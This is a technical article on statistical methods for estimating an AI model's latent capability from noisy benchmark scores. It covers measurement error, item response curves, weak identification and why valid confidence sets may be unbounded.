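# Estimating an AI model's latent capability from noisy benchmark scores, with valid confidence sets

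## What a latent capability is and what a valid confidence set must do

A latent capability is an unobserved property of an AI model that, by assumption, drives the model's scores on several benchmarks. Examples include mathematical reasoning and skill at finding flaws in software. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the observed quantity is the score, usually a percentage correct. Social scientists call a property like this a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure the way they would measure a person's height.

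For more than a century, psychologists have inferred abilities from test answers, in a field called psychometrics. Economists have done parallel work on errors in variables, meaning regressions in which an explanatory variable such as income is measured with error. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, take the strong view that AI benchmarks are tests in the psychometric sense and that the old methods apply to them directly. Many of those methods do carry over with little change, but it is less clear that their guarantees do. The most important guarantee here is that a confidence set, which is a set of values computed from the data, contains the true value at least as often as the analyst promises.

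### One score, three targets

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 of them. A reader can take the reported score of 98% as an estimate of at least three different things.

The narrowest target is the average accuracy Astra would reach over endless reruns of these 50 problems. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, to save time and money, so even this average is uncertain.

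A reader may instead care about accuracy on all the problems of this kind that physicists could have contributed. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call this generalized accuracy, and call accuracy on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy. The usual interval is the average score plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, its summary of that work, this interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. The interval allows for chance in which questions went into the benchmark, which doesn't apply when the set of questions is fixed.

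The recipe also treats the questions as random draws from the wider pool of "all such problems", but that population is vaguely defined. Chandra and colleagues mostly invited experts they knew, and they concede that some fields lend themselves better than others to hard calculations with a checkable answer.

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* separates two inferences from a benchmark score. The first, from a sample of questions to more questions of the same kind, is ordinary statistics, and larger samples improve it. The second is from the questions to the construct, which here is the capability behind the score. This inference depends on what causes the scores, so a tighter interval doesn't make it more valid. In the chapter's example, the makers of a coding benchmark copied its questions from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change between runs, but the top models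 are the ones that trained on the site.

Astra's case is milder. With web search switched off, it still solved 46 of the 50 problems. Many of them rely on formulas from papers that the agents could not look up without search, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorized large parts of the literature. Knowing the literature is arguably part of a physicist's skill. They also point out that theorists do more than solve well-posed problems, and that current agents are not good at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. The 98% score is therefore decent evidence about Astra's capability for well-defined calculations, but fairly weak evidence about its capability for physics research.

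### How capability turns into a score

Getting from scores to a capability takes a model of how the scores arise. The simplest is a straight line:

X_j = μ_j + λ_j θ + ε_j

Here X_j is a model's score on benchmark j, and θ is its latent capability, which has no subscript because it is the same for every benchmark. The intercept μ_j is the expected score of a model with θ = 0, so an easy benchmark has a high μ_j. The loading λ_j is how many points the expected score rises when θ rises by one. The error ε_j is everything else that affects the score. If μ_j is 40 and λ_j is 10, a model with θ = 2 should score about 60, and a score of 63 means an error of 3. Each X_j is called a proxy, or indicator, for θ.

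This differs slightly from the oldest version of the idea, which Truong and Koyejo write as X = T + E. The true score T is the average a test taker would get over many hypothetical repetitions of the test, so it is specific to that test, whereas θ is supposed to exist whether or not anyone gives the test. If a benchmark has oddly phrased questions that one model handles well, they permanently raise that model's T. In the linear model above, the same effect is part of ε_j.

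Straight lines cannot be right near 0% and 100%, so most work on benchmarks uses an S-shaped curve instead:

expected score = σ(α(θ − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

D is the difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%, and α is the slope, which serves as the loading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits this curve to whole benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses it for single questions, where it gives the chance of a correct answer. Psychometricians call it an item response model, where an item is one question.

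With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, three units above 95%, and four units above 98%. The curve flattens quickly, so for strong models a small change in score means a large change in estimated capability. Astra's 49 out of 50 on the physics benchmark puts it 3.9 units above the difficulty, but one more correct answer would have made the estimate infinite. If we treat the problems as random draws, an exact 95% interval for the underlying accuracy runs from about 89% to 99.9%, which corresponds to 2.1 to 7.6 units above the difficulty. A nearly saturated benchmark therefore gives a usable lower limit on θ but almost no upper limit.

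The standard way to combine several benchmarks also assumes local independence, which means that a model's scores on different benchmarks are independent once θ is fixed. All the correlation between benchmarks must then come from θ.

### Classical and nonclassical error

Classical measurement error has mean zero and is independent of the true value and of everything else in the analysis. Rerun noise on a benchmark of middling difficulty comes close, because an agent's good and bad luck average out over many attempts, whatever its capability. Near the ceiling, however, the error is not independent of capability, since a model that solves everything has almost no spread in its error. Evdokimov and Zeleneev (2023), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation with Non-Classical Errors-in-Variables*, call error "weakly classical" when it averages zero at every true value but its spread may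 vary.

Nonclassical error is related to the true value, to the errors in other proxies or to the outcome under study. Faulty answer keys are an example. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six physics benchmarks and found that most of the "wrong" answers they audited came from bad keys, bad graders or ill-posed questions. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, correction raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47.3% to 78.7% and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41.0% to 64.9%. The error was larger for the stronger model, at about −31 points compared with −24 for the weaker.

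We should expect this pattern because a wrong key doesn't lower the score of a model that would have missed the question anyway. If a share f of the questions have wrong keys and a model can solve a share p, its score is near (1 − f)p, so the error, −fp, grows in magnitude with p.

Ansari and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the HLE-Physics figures alone are weak evidence for it. The corrected scores come from the 116 of 202 questions that remained after the audit. The auditors also checked only questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, so dropping bad questions helps that model most. On CritPt, a benchmark whose audit did not select questions this way, the gap between original and corrected scores also grows with the corrected score across three models, but it does not on a third benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory.

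Error that is proportional to the true score shrinks the gaps between models' scores without changing their ranking. GPT-5.6-Sol led Gemini by 6 points on HLE-Physics before correction and by 14 after. In the linear model, a lower loading would account for this. Errors that several benchmarks share are worse because they look just like capability in the data. For example, if two benchmarks draw on the same web pages, models that have trained on those pages will score higher on both.

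### Reliability and attenuation

Suppose an analyst wants to know how some outcome Y, such as the price that customers pay for a model, moves with capability: Y = βθ + v, where v is unrelated to θ. Nobody has θ, so the analyst uses a proxy, rescaled so that it reads W = θ + u with classical error u. An ordinary regression of Y on W estimates the covariance of the two divided by the variance of W. The noise u is unrelated to Y and drops out of the first, but it stays in the second:

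Cov(Y, W) = Cov(βθ + v, θ + u) = β Var(θ)

Var(W) = Var(θ) + Var(u)

slope = β × Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(u)) = βρ

The fraction ρ = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + Var(u)) is the reliability ratio, the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the latent quantity. It lies between 0 and 1, so the estimated slope shrinks towards zero, which is called attenuation. With a true slope of 1, Var(θ) = 0.7 and Var(u) = 0.3, the reliability ratio is 0.7 and so is the estimated slope. Noise in Y makes the estimate less precise but doesn't shrink it.

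The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014) credits him with splitting an observed score into a true score and an error, and with using parallel tests to measure reliability. If two tests measure the same θ on the same scale with equally large, unrelated errors, the correlation between them equals their reliability, ρ. Spearman used reliabilities to correct the correlation between two noisy measures, dividing it by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

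Two runs of the same benchmark on an AI model are not parallel tests with unrelated errors, because they use the same items. *Quantifying construct validity* distinguishes errors caused by passing circumstances from errors caused by the items themselves, such as confusing phrasing. Both runs share all the item errors, so their agreement shows how repeatable the score is and will usually overstate how well it tracks the capability.

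### What coverage requires

A rule for computing 95% confidence sets has correct coverage if, over repeated samples, at least 95% of its sets contain the true value of θ. This must hold for every possible value of θ and of the other unknowns (the loadings, the difficulties, and the variance of the errors). The probability is a property of the rule, because any one set, once computed, either contains the true value or doesn't.

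A confidence interval's actual coverage can be far from its stated level, even when no latent variable is involved. An agent whose true accuracy is 98% will get all of 50 random questions right about 36% of the time. When it does, the standard deviation of the question scores is zero, so the usual 95% interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true accuracy. The interval's actual coverage is therefore about 64%.

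A 95% credible interval, unlike a confidence set, is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability for θ. The posterior comes from updating a prior, a probability distribution for θ chosen before seeing any scores, with the data. If models were random draws from the prior, and the rest of the statistical model were right, these intervals would contain the true θ 95% of the time on average across models. Coverage for a particular model may be much higher or lower. For example, suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single proxy has error variance 1. The 95% credible interval is then half the observed value, plus or minus 1.39. It covers the truth in more than 99% of samples for a model at θ = 0, but in only about 41% for a model at θ = 3, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. The newest and strongest models are far from the prior mean, and people most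 want intervals for those models.

### What more data cannot settle

Adding data does not remove attenuation, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out for correlations, although it does reduce sampling error. More data can even make an interval less likely to contain the true value. Suppose that, in the example with a true slope of 1 and reliability 0.7, Var(v) is 0.5 and all the variables are normal. The ordinary 95% interval for the slope then contains the true value about 30% of the time with 50 models, about 5% with 100, and practically never with 1,000, because it narrows around 0.7 as the number of models grows.

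To correct the slope, the analyst needs ρ, which cannot be estimated from a single proxy. The scores on one benchmark determine only Var(W), the sum of Var(θ) and Var(u), and any split of that sum fits equally well. Even unlimited data of this kind would not determine ρ, so ρ is not identified. But if the analyst can defend the claim that ρ is at least 0.5, a regression slope of 0.7 implies a true slope between 0.7 and 1.4. Econometricians call that range the identified set. A confidence set that is valid for every slope in the range cannot shrink below it, however many models the regression includes.

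Scores can also leave the number of capabilities undetermined. In the Stanford chapter's example, two related abilities explain the correlations among four test items just as well as one general ability plus two narrower, unrelated ones. The two explanations can imply identical covariances, so we cannot choose between them from the scores alone.

Benchmark scores cannot identify the origin or unit of θ's scale, as Ho and colleagues explain for their curve. Adding the same number to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves θ − D unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. The predicted scores also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and every slope is halved. Someone therefore has to choose the origin and unit, a step called normalization. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to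 1. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which is meaningful only relative to other values on the scale. The choice also affects the interval around that figure, because fixing WinoGrande's difficulty treats it as known exactly and moves the uncertainty about it into the intervals for all the models and the other benchmarks.

Ratios of distances between models are the same under any choice of origin and unit. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on the same scale and o1-mini is at 2.16, so o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But that comparison depends on the logistic shape of the curve. Evdokimov and Zeleneev show that if nothing restricts how the true value maps into its proxy and into the outcome, any strictly increasing transformation of the true value fits just as well, so only the order of the models can be determined. One solution is to tie the scale to an outcome with its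 own units, such as earnings in studies of children's skills.

### A population and one model

Evdokimov and Zeleneev want to estimate a regression function, the average outcome among people whose true value is x. With enough people and a suitable second variable, an analyst can estimate that function well and still have little idea of any one person's true value. Much econometric work on measurement error has similar targets, such as a slope or the distribution of a skill in a population. People who evaluate AI, however, mostly want to know the capability of one particular model.

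The two tasks need different data. Even if the analyst knows the exact intercept, loading and error variance of the earlier proxy with reliability 0.7, one score locates a model only to within 1.96 × √0.3, or about 1.07 either way, on a scale where the standard deviation across models is 0.84. Data from thousands of additional models would not narrow this interval, but scoring the same model on three more benchmarks of the same quality, with independent errors, would halve it.

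Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that AI evaluators have an advantage because a model can answer thousands of test items, while a person usually can't. If each item's slope and difficulty are known, estimating the model's θ is routine. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ that makes the observed pattern of successes and failures most probable. But slopes and difficulties are themselves estimates, often from the scores of a modest number of other models, and an interval that treats them as exact will tend to be too narrow.

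### What a "safety level" might be

A model's "level of safety" can refer to different quantities. Sometimes it means a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. A rate has a natural zero and unit, and the difficulty lies in choosing the requests and grading the answers. Sometimes it means a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Estimating that capability means estimating θ, with the same difficulties as for other capabilities, and the upper end of the confidence set matters most.

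A safety level may also be a propensity, a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers treats propensities as a source of risk separate from capabilities, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that the usual S-shaped curve does not suit them, because too much of a tendency can do as much harm as too little. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. A reckless agent and an overcautious one both pass up the middle option, which has the best average payoff. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

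chance of success = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

The limits b_l and b_u mark the band of tendencies that suits the item, a sets how sharply success falls off outside that band, and A scales the peak to 1. The probability of success rises and then falls as θ increases, so an intermediate success rate on similar items fits two values of θ, one on each side of the peak. A valid confidence set may therefore consist of two separate intervals until the evaluator adds items with different bands.

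A model's propensity also depends on its instructions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to shift the same model along a scale from −3 to +3. The estimated θ therefore describes the model together with its system prompt, and a confidence set for it does not apply to the same model under a different prompt.

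## One model scored on one benchmark

A model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly on a hypothetical benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is 145.4 and its slope is 0.21, values chosen to resemble those behind Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The analyst wants a 95% confidence set for the model's capability, θ. Suppose for now that the analyst knows the curve exactly, and that the model has the same chance p of getting each question right, independently of the others. The analyst then finds an interval for p and converts it into an interval for θ.

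### Intervals for accuracy

The textbook recipe, called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the observed accuracy, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from 53.2% to 66.8%. Its weakness is that the standard error comes from p̂ itself, so a luckily high score makes the error look small.

The Wilson interval avoids this by testing every possible value of p and keeping those that the test does not reject. The test uses the standard error that would hold if that value were the true one, so p stays in when

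|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p gives

(np̂ + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z √(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)/(n + z²)

which is 53.1% to 66.5% in the example. As Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains, the centre of this interval is the accuracy the model would have after about four extra answers, half of them right and half wrong.

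The Clopper–Pearson interval also comes from testing each p, but with exact binomial probabilities. It excludes any p that gives less than a 2.5% chance of 120 or more right answers, or less than a 2.5% chance of 120 or fewer. The result is about 53% to 67%, so with 200 questions and a middling score the choice of method hardly matters.

The choice of interval matters a lot for short tests and high scores. Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 items with true accuracies from 50% to 95%, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Anglin studies programs that sort texts into categories, but the arithmetic is the same. With fewer than 50 items and a high true accuracy, nominal 95% Wald intervals often had coverage below 90%, and sometimes 60% or lower. Their coverage also varied erratically with sample size, because the number of right answers must be a whole number.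 Wilson intervals had coverage close to 95%. Clopper–Pearson coverage never fell below 95%, but the intervals were slightly wider.

The percentile bootstrap, which resamples the answers many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores, had much the same problem as the Wald interval. If every answer is correct, every resample is all correct too, so the interval has zero width. Anglin also calculates that estimating a true accuracy of 90% to within 5 points takes about 145 items, and to within 2.5 points about 560.

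Published charts often show error bars narrower than any of these intervals. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that AI developers who draw error bars at all usually extend them one standard error on either side of the score, a range that contains the true value only about 68% of the time. In the example, that bar would run from 56.5% to 63.5%.

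### Clustered questions and repeated runs

The formulas require the 200 answers to be independent. Many benchmarks have several questions about the same passage or the same piece of software, and a model that misreads the passage may miss all of them. If r is the share of the variance in correctness that lies between these clusters of questions, and m is the number of questions in each cluster, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)r times the value the formulas give. This factor is called the design effect. With 40 passages, 5 questions on each and r = 0.3, it is 2.2, so the 200 answers give about as much precision as 91 independent ones. The Wald interval widens to about 50% to 70%.

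Anglin also tested this correction on a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each, with a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average and r of about 0.1. In samples of 20 people with about 30 texts each, the Agresti–Coull interval (a simplified Wilson interval) had 93.0% coverage when based on the reduced sample size, and 94.7% after a further correction for having only 20 people. The second correction matters because the number of clusters (here, people) limits how well we can estimate the variation between them, however many texts each one supplies.

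Repeated runs are a special case in which each question is a cluster of attempts. Suppose the total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 consists of 0.16 from differences between questions in the model's chance of success and 0.08 from luck within a question. A single run then gives a standard error of 3.5 points for accuracy on questions of this kind. Ten runs reduce it to 2.9, and infinitely many would only reduce it to 2.8. An analyst who treats the 2,000 answers from ten runs as independent would report 1.1. That figure is wrong even if the target is accuracy on these 200 questions, for which the standard error after ten runs is 0.6.

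Some of the variation between questions comes from their difficulty, which a known curve already accounts for. The rest comes from the model's own strengths and weaknesses on particular questions, which count as error when estimating θ. The binomial formula for a single run counts all of the variation, including difficulty, so its interval tends to be too wide, provided that those strengths and weaknesses are unrelated from one question to the next.

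### From accuracy to capability

Solving p = σ(α(θ − D)) for θ gives

θ = D + (1/α) ln(p/(1 − p))

where the logarithm is the log-odds of a right answer. The analyst puts the two ends of the interval for p through this formula. Because the curve always rises, the new interval contains the true θ exactly when the old one contains the true p, so the coverage carries over unchanged.

The Wald interval of 53.2% to 66.8% in accuracy corresponds to a capability interval of 146.0 to 148.7, around an estimate of 147.3. If the slope were 0.08, the same score would give an estimate of 150.5 and an interval of 147.0 to 154.1. This interval is wider, even though the accuracy is known equally well, because a given change in accuracy corresponds to a larger change in capability on a flatter benchmark.

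That doesn't make steep benchmarks better everywhere. The standard error of the estimated capability is approximately

1/(α √(np(1 − p)))

For a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, this is 0.7 units with slope 0.21 and 1.8 with slope 0.08. For a model 20 units higher, the figures are 2.8 and 2.4, so the flat benchmark is more precise. The steep benchmark loses precision there because the model's expected score is already 98.5%, which leaves little room to score higher, compared with 83% on the flat one. Test designers therefore have to choose between questions of similar difficulty, which make a steep curve that is precise over a narrow range of capability, and questions of very different difficulty, which make a flat curve that is moderately precise over a wide range.

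Suppose the model gets all 200 questions right. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit for p solves p²⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives 98.2%, or θ = 164.4 with the steeper slope. There is no upper limit, because the chance of a perfect score rises toward 1 as θ increases, so a perfect score can never be evidence against a very high θ. A perfect score on a test ten times longer would raise the lower limit by about 11 units but still give no upper limit. By the same argument, a score of zero gives no lower limit.

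### What the binomial interval leaves out

All of this assumes that chance is the only source of error. Errors that affect many questions at once, or that depend on how the test was run, do not shrink as the number of questions grows.

Wrong answer keys are the most familiar example. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is at least 1.2% of the questions, which matters much more for a model scoring 98% than for one scoring 60%.

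Suppose that 5% of the imagined benchmark's answer keys are wrong and that correct answers to those questions are always marked wrong. A score of 60% then implies a true accuracy of 63.2%, and the estimated capability rises from 147.3 to 148.0, about one standard error. A score of 94% implies a true accuracy of 98.9%, and the estimate rises from 158.5 to 167.0. The uncorrected Wilson interval for the 94% score is 155.8 to 161.2, which does not contain the corrected estimate. The corrected interval starts at 159.0 and has no upper limit, because 95% is the highest score any model could get and the data do not exclude it.

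Correcting for bad keys requires knowing how common they are, and finding them by hand is slow. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes statistics that flag suspicious questions for experts to review, including ambiguous questions and those where the grader rejects "4.00" because the key has "4". The method assumes that all the questions measure one ability. A question that strong models miss and weak ones get right may be faulty, but it may also measure something else, so experts must still review it. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent instead examines each task for gaps in its specification, hidden dependencies on the software environment and weak grading rules.

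Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, has also taken up this work. The July issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) advertised a job in "Benchmark Reviews" for a researcher who would publish critiques and reviews of AI benchmarks. The October issue (Stewart, 2026) announced a benchmark auditing initiative.

Guessing pushes scores the other way. On four-choice questions a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%, so the curve should start there:

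expected score = 0.25 + 0.75 σ(α(θ − D))

With this curve and the same difficulty and slope, 120 right answers out of 200 give an interval of 143.0 to 146.5. The curve without guessing gave 146.0 to 148.7, so the two intervals barely overlap. The new interval is wider because some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which carry no information about capability.

Prompts are harder to correct for. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, write the result on question i as

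φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + ε_i

Here θ_i is the model's average accuracy over all natural ways of asking the question, s(x_i) is the effect of the benchmark's wording, and ε_i is luck. If one author writes all the questions in a similar style, the wording effects may not cancel out. Jo and Wilson prove that the scores then can't identify θ_i, since adding a constant to θ_i and subtracting it from s leaves the data unchanged.

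They compared the original wording with many rewordings for seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave systematically higher or lower scores, by as much as 15 points, and the direction varied from model to model. In the running example, an error of 15 points either way would put the capability anywhere from 144.4 to 150.6, before allowing for chance. The largest of these models had only 7 billion parameters, and stronger models are probably less sensitive to wording on questions they find easy. But Jo and Wilson found the bias in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 too, and they expect it to persist on the hardest problems. They propose asking each question in many wordings, then computing the interval by resampling whole questions, each with all its rewordings.

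Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* argues that every stage of running a benchmark involves choices that can change the result. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that in Epoch AI's tests, one model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of about 200 graduate-level science questions, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Some of that range may be luck, since the test is so short. Epoch AI uses each developer's default temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) and an empty system prompt for every model. This makes the comparison more consistent, but the set-up can still suit some models better than others.

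Training adds another kind of noise, which rerunning a benchmark won't reveal. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) scored the last 30 saved versions of a one-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a science quiz, and the scores spanned 1.7 points. This is probably because each version happened to be right on slightly different questions, not because the model's knowledge of science kept changing. That luck is fixed in the weights of whichever version the developer releases, so running the quiz again will reproduce it.

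### When the slope is an estimate

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the curve. In practice, the analyst estimates the slope from other models' scores, so the slope has its own standard error. This is a much more serious problem than one more source of noise.

Write L for the log-odds of the new model's true accuracy, so that L = α(θ − D). The model's distance above the difficulty is then a ratio:

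θ − D = L/α

A score of 120 out of 200 gives an estimate L̂ = 0.41 with a standard error s_L of 0.14. The estimated slope α̂, with standard error s_α, comes from the other models. To keep the algebra short, we assume that the analyst still knows D and that the two estimates are normal and independent.

The usual approach divides L̂ by α̂ and attaches an approximate standard error to the result, which gives a Wald interval again. The alternative is to test each possible distance δ, as Wilson's method does for p. If δ is the true distance, then L − δα is zero, so L̂ − δα̂ has mean zero and variance s_L² + δ²s_α². The analyst keeps δ when

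(L̂ − δα̂)² ≤ z²(s_L² + δ²s_α²)

or, with the terms collected,

(α̂² − z²s_α²)δ² − 2L̂α̂δ + (L̂² − z²s_L²) ≤ 0

The values of δ that pass make up the Fieller set. Its shape depends on the coefficient of δ². If the estimated slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the coefficient is positive, the parabola opens upwards, and the set is a finite interval. If the estimated slope is closer to zero, the parabola opens downwards and the set is unbounded.

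Suppose first that the slope is estimated at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.03. The confidence set for θ then runs from 146.5 to 156.6. If the slope were known to be exactly 0.10, the set would run from 146.6 to 152.3. Uncertainty about the slope mostly raises the upper end, because a flatter curve would put the same score further above the difficulty.

With a standard error of 0.06, the estimated slope is only 1.67 standard errors from zero. The set then contains every θ above 146.4 and every θ below 123.2. It includes the lower range because the data do not rule out a negative slope, which would mean that a good score indicates low capability. An analyst who is sure that the slope is positive can drop the lower range, after a small adjustment to the test to keep the coverage right, but the set still has no upper limit. If the model had answered only 105 questions correctly, the set would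 have contained every value of θ.

The Wald interval for the same data, with the standard error of 0.06, runs from 143.9 to 155.0. A reader could not tell from this interval that the data are compatible with a capability of 200.

Even the Fieller set overstates how informative the data are here, because it treats the other models' capabilities as known. If those are also noisy estimates, attenuation shrinks the estimated slope towards zero. With a reliability ratio of 0.7, for example, an estimated slope of 0.10 reflects a true slope of about 0.14. Dividing by the smaller slope exaggerates the distance between a model's estimated capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

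### Why an interval that is always finite must fail

For most errors-in-variables regressions, and for using a fitted line to infer a cause from its outcome, no confidence interval for the key parameters has both positive confidence and finite expected length. Gleser and Hwang (1987) proved this in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models*. "Confidence" here means the lowest coverage over all possible values of the unknowns. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, stress that a larger sample doesn't help, because sets of finite diameter have a minimum coverage of zero at any fixed sample size.

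Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, generalised the result. Let ψ be the quantity of interest and 1 − a the promised coverage. Suppose that there is a trouble spot in the space of unknown parameters where the data carry no information about ψ. Suppose also that, arbitrarily close to this spot, ψ can take any value in an unbounded range, while the distribution of the data approaches the same limit whichever value ψ has. Under some technical conditions, Dufour proves that:

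- a set with coverage of at least 1 − a everywhere away from the trouble spot must be unbounded with probability at least 1 − a at the spot itself;
- if every outcome that is possible at the trouble spot is also possible everywhere else, such a set has some chance of being unbounded whatever the true parameters are;
- under the same condition, a set that is certain to be bounded at even one parameter value has a minimum coverage of zero.

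In the benchmark example, ψ is the distance θ − D, and the problem arises where α and L are both zero. The reason for the theorem is easiest to see there. If a model's capability stays 1,000 units above the difficulty while the slope shrinks towards zero, its expected score approaches 50%. The same happens at any other fixed distance, such as 1 unit or a million. When the slope is close enough to zero, the data have nearly the same distribution at all these distances, and a valid 95% set must contain the true distance at least 95% of the time in each case. So when the slope is zero, the set must contain each of these distances at least 95% of the time under a single distribution of the data. Because the distances can be arbitrarily large, the set must be unbounded at least 95% of the time.

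Dufour's second result then follows because we can never be certain from the data that the slope isn't zero. With normally distributed errors, any estimates that could arise from a slope of zero could also arise from a slope of 0.2, though perhaps very rarely. The confidence set depends only on the data, so it must sometimes be unbounded when the slope is 0.2 too.

This theorem is about the worst case. When the slope is well estimated, the Wald interval's coverage can be close to 95%, but it drops when the slope is small relative to its standard error. For example, if the true slope is 0.02, its standard error is 0.06 and the model is 30 units above the benchmark's difficulty, the interval contains the true capability in a little under 60% of samples. Dufour explains that no corrected standard error or bootstrap can fix this if the resulting interval is always finite. Ruling out a slope of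 exactly zero doesn't help either, because the problem comes from slopes near zero.

Reporting the Fieller set only when it is finite fails for the same reason. Tsao (1998) showed that, among the samples in which the set is finite, its minimum coverage is again zero. Assuming in advance that capability lies in some range, say 100 to 200, also fails for this reason. In *On the asymptotic validity of confidence sets for linear functionals*, Smucler, Robins and Rotnitzky (2025) study a broad class of causal effects and find that ordinary intervals are still invalid when the range is limited. Under some distributions of the data, a valid 95% set must span the whole permitted range nearly 90% of the time or more, even in large samples.

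Economists have faced this problem for decades in instrumental-variables regression, which estimates an effect by dividing one estimated slope by another. They call it weak identification when the slope in the denominator is close to zero. Moreira and Schlemper (2026), in *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification*, reanalysed how strongly consumption growth responds to interest rates in eleven countries. For the United States, the conventional interval was −0.09 to 0.20. Of the methods that remain valid under weak identification, one gave a set containing every real number and another gave an empty set, meaning that the test rejected every value. Dufour interprets an empty set as evidence against the statistical model.

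Moreira and Schlemper also warn that an unbounded set can look bounded because analysts usually compute these sets by testing values on a finite grid. In more than 40% of 158 specifications from five well-known applications, standard software incorrectly classified the set as bounded or unbounded. A search over capabilities from 100 to 200 would make the same mistake if it reported 200 as the upper limit of an unbounded set.

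Valid confidence sets exist, but the theorems rule out one that is always finite. The Fieller set is valid, and *Asymptotically honest confidence sets for structural errors-in-variables models* (Huwang, 1996) constructs others for regressions in which the analyst knows the variance of the measurement error.

### What a lower limit on the slope buys

One could object that nobody believes a serious benchmark has a slope of 0.0001. If the analyst can defend a positive lower limit on the slope, the theorems no longer apply, because the limit excludes the slopes near zero that cause the problem.

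In the case with no upper limit, the slope was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.06. The upper end of the 95% interval for L is 0.69. If the slope is at least 0.05, the model can't be more than 0.69/0.05 = 13.8 units above the difficulty unless L is above 0.69. So 159.2 is an upper limit for θ with at least 97.5% coverage. If the analyst can only defend a slope of at least 0.025, the limit becomes 172.9. Halving the assumed minimum slope doubles the distance between the difficulty and the limit, so the result depends largely on that assumption.

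Setting a lower limit on the slope is reasonable, but the limit has to come from somewhere other than the data that gave the imprecise slope. The best source is probably the slopes of older benchmarks, assuming the new one resembles them. That assumption may well be wrong for the benchmarks that need it. A new benchmark that mixes moderately hard problems with nearly impossible ones will have a flatter curve than an older exam whose questions are all about equally hard. If the true slope is below the assumed limit, the interval loses its coverage guarantee but looks just as precise.

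A Bayesian analysis makes the same kind of assumption less visibly, through its prior. A prior that gives little weight to slopes near zero normally produces a finite credible interval. By Dufour's result, the minimum coverage of such intervals over all positive slopes is zero, so a reader needs to see the prior to judge the interval.

### A new benchmark that nearly every model fails

Benchmark developers like to publish tests that current models can't do, so that the tests stay useful for longer. The slope is hardest to estimate when models can't do the test.

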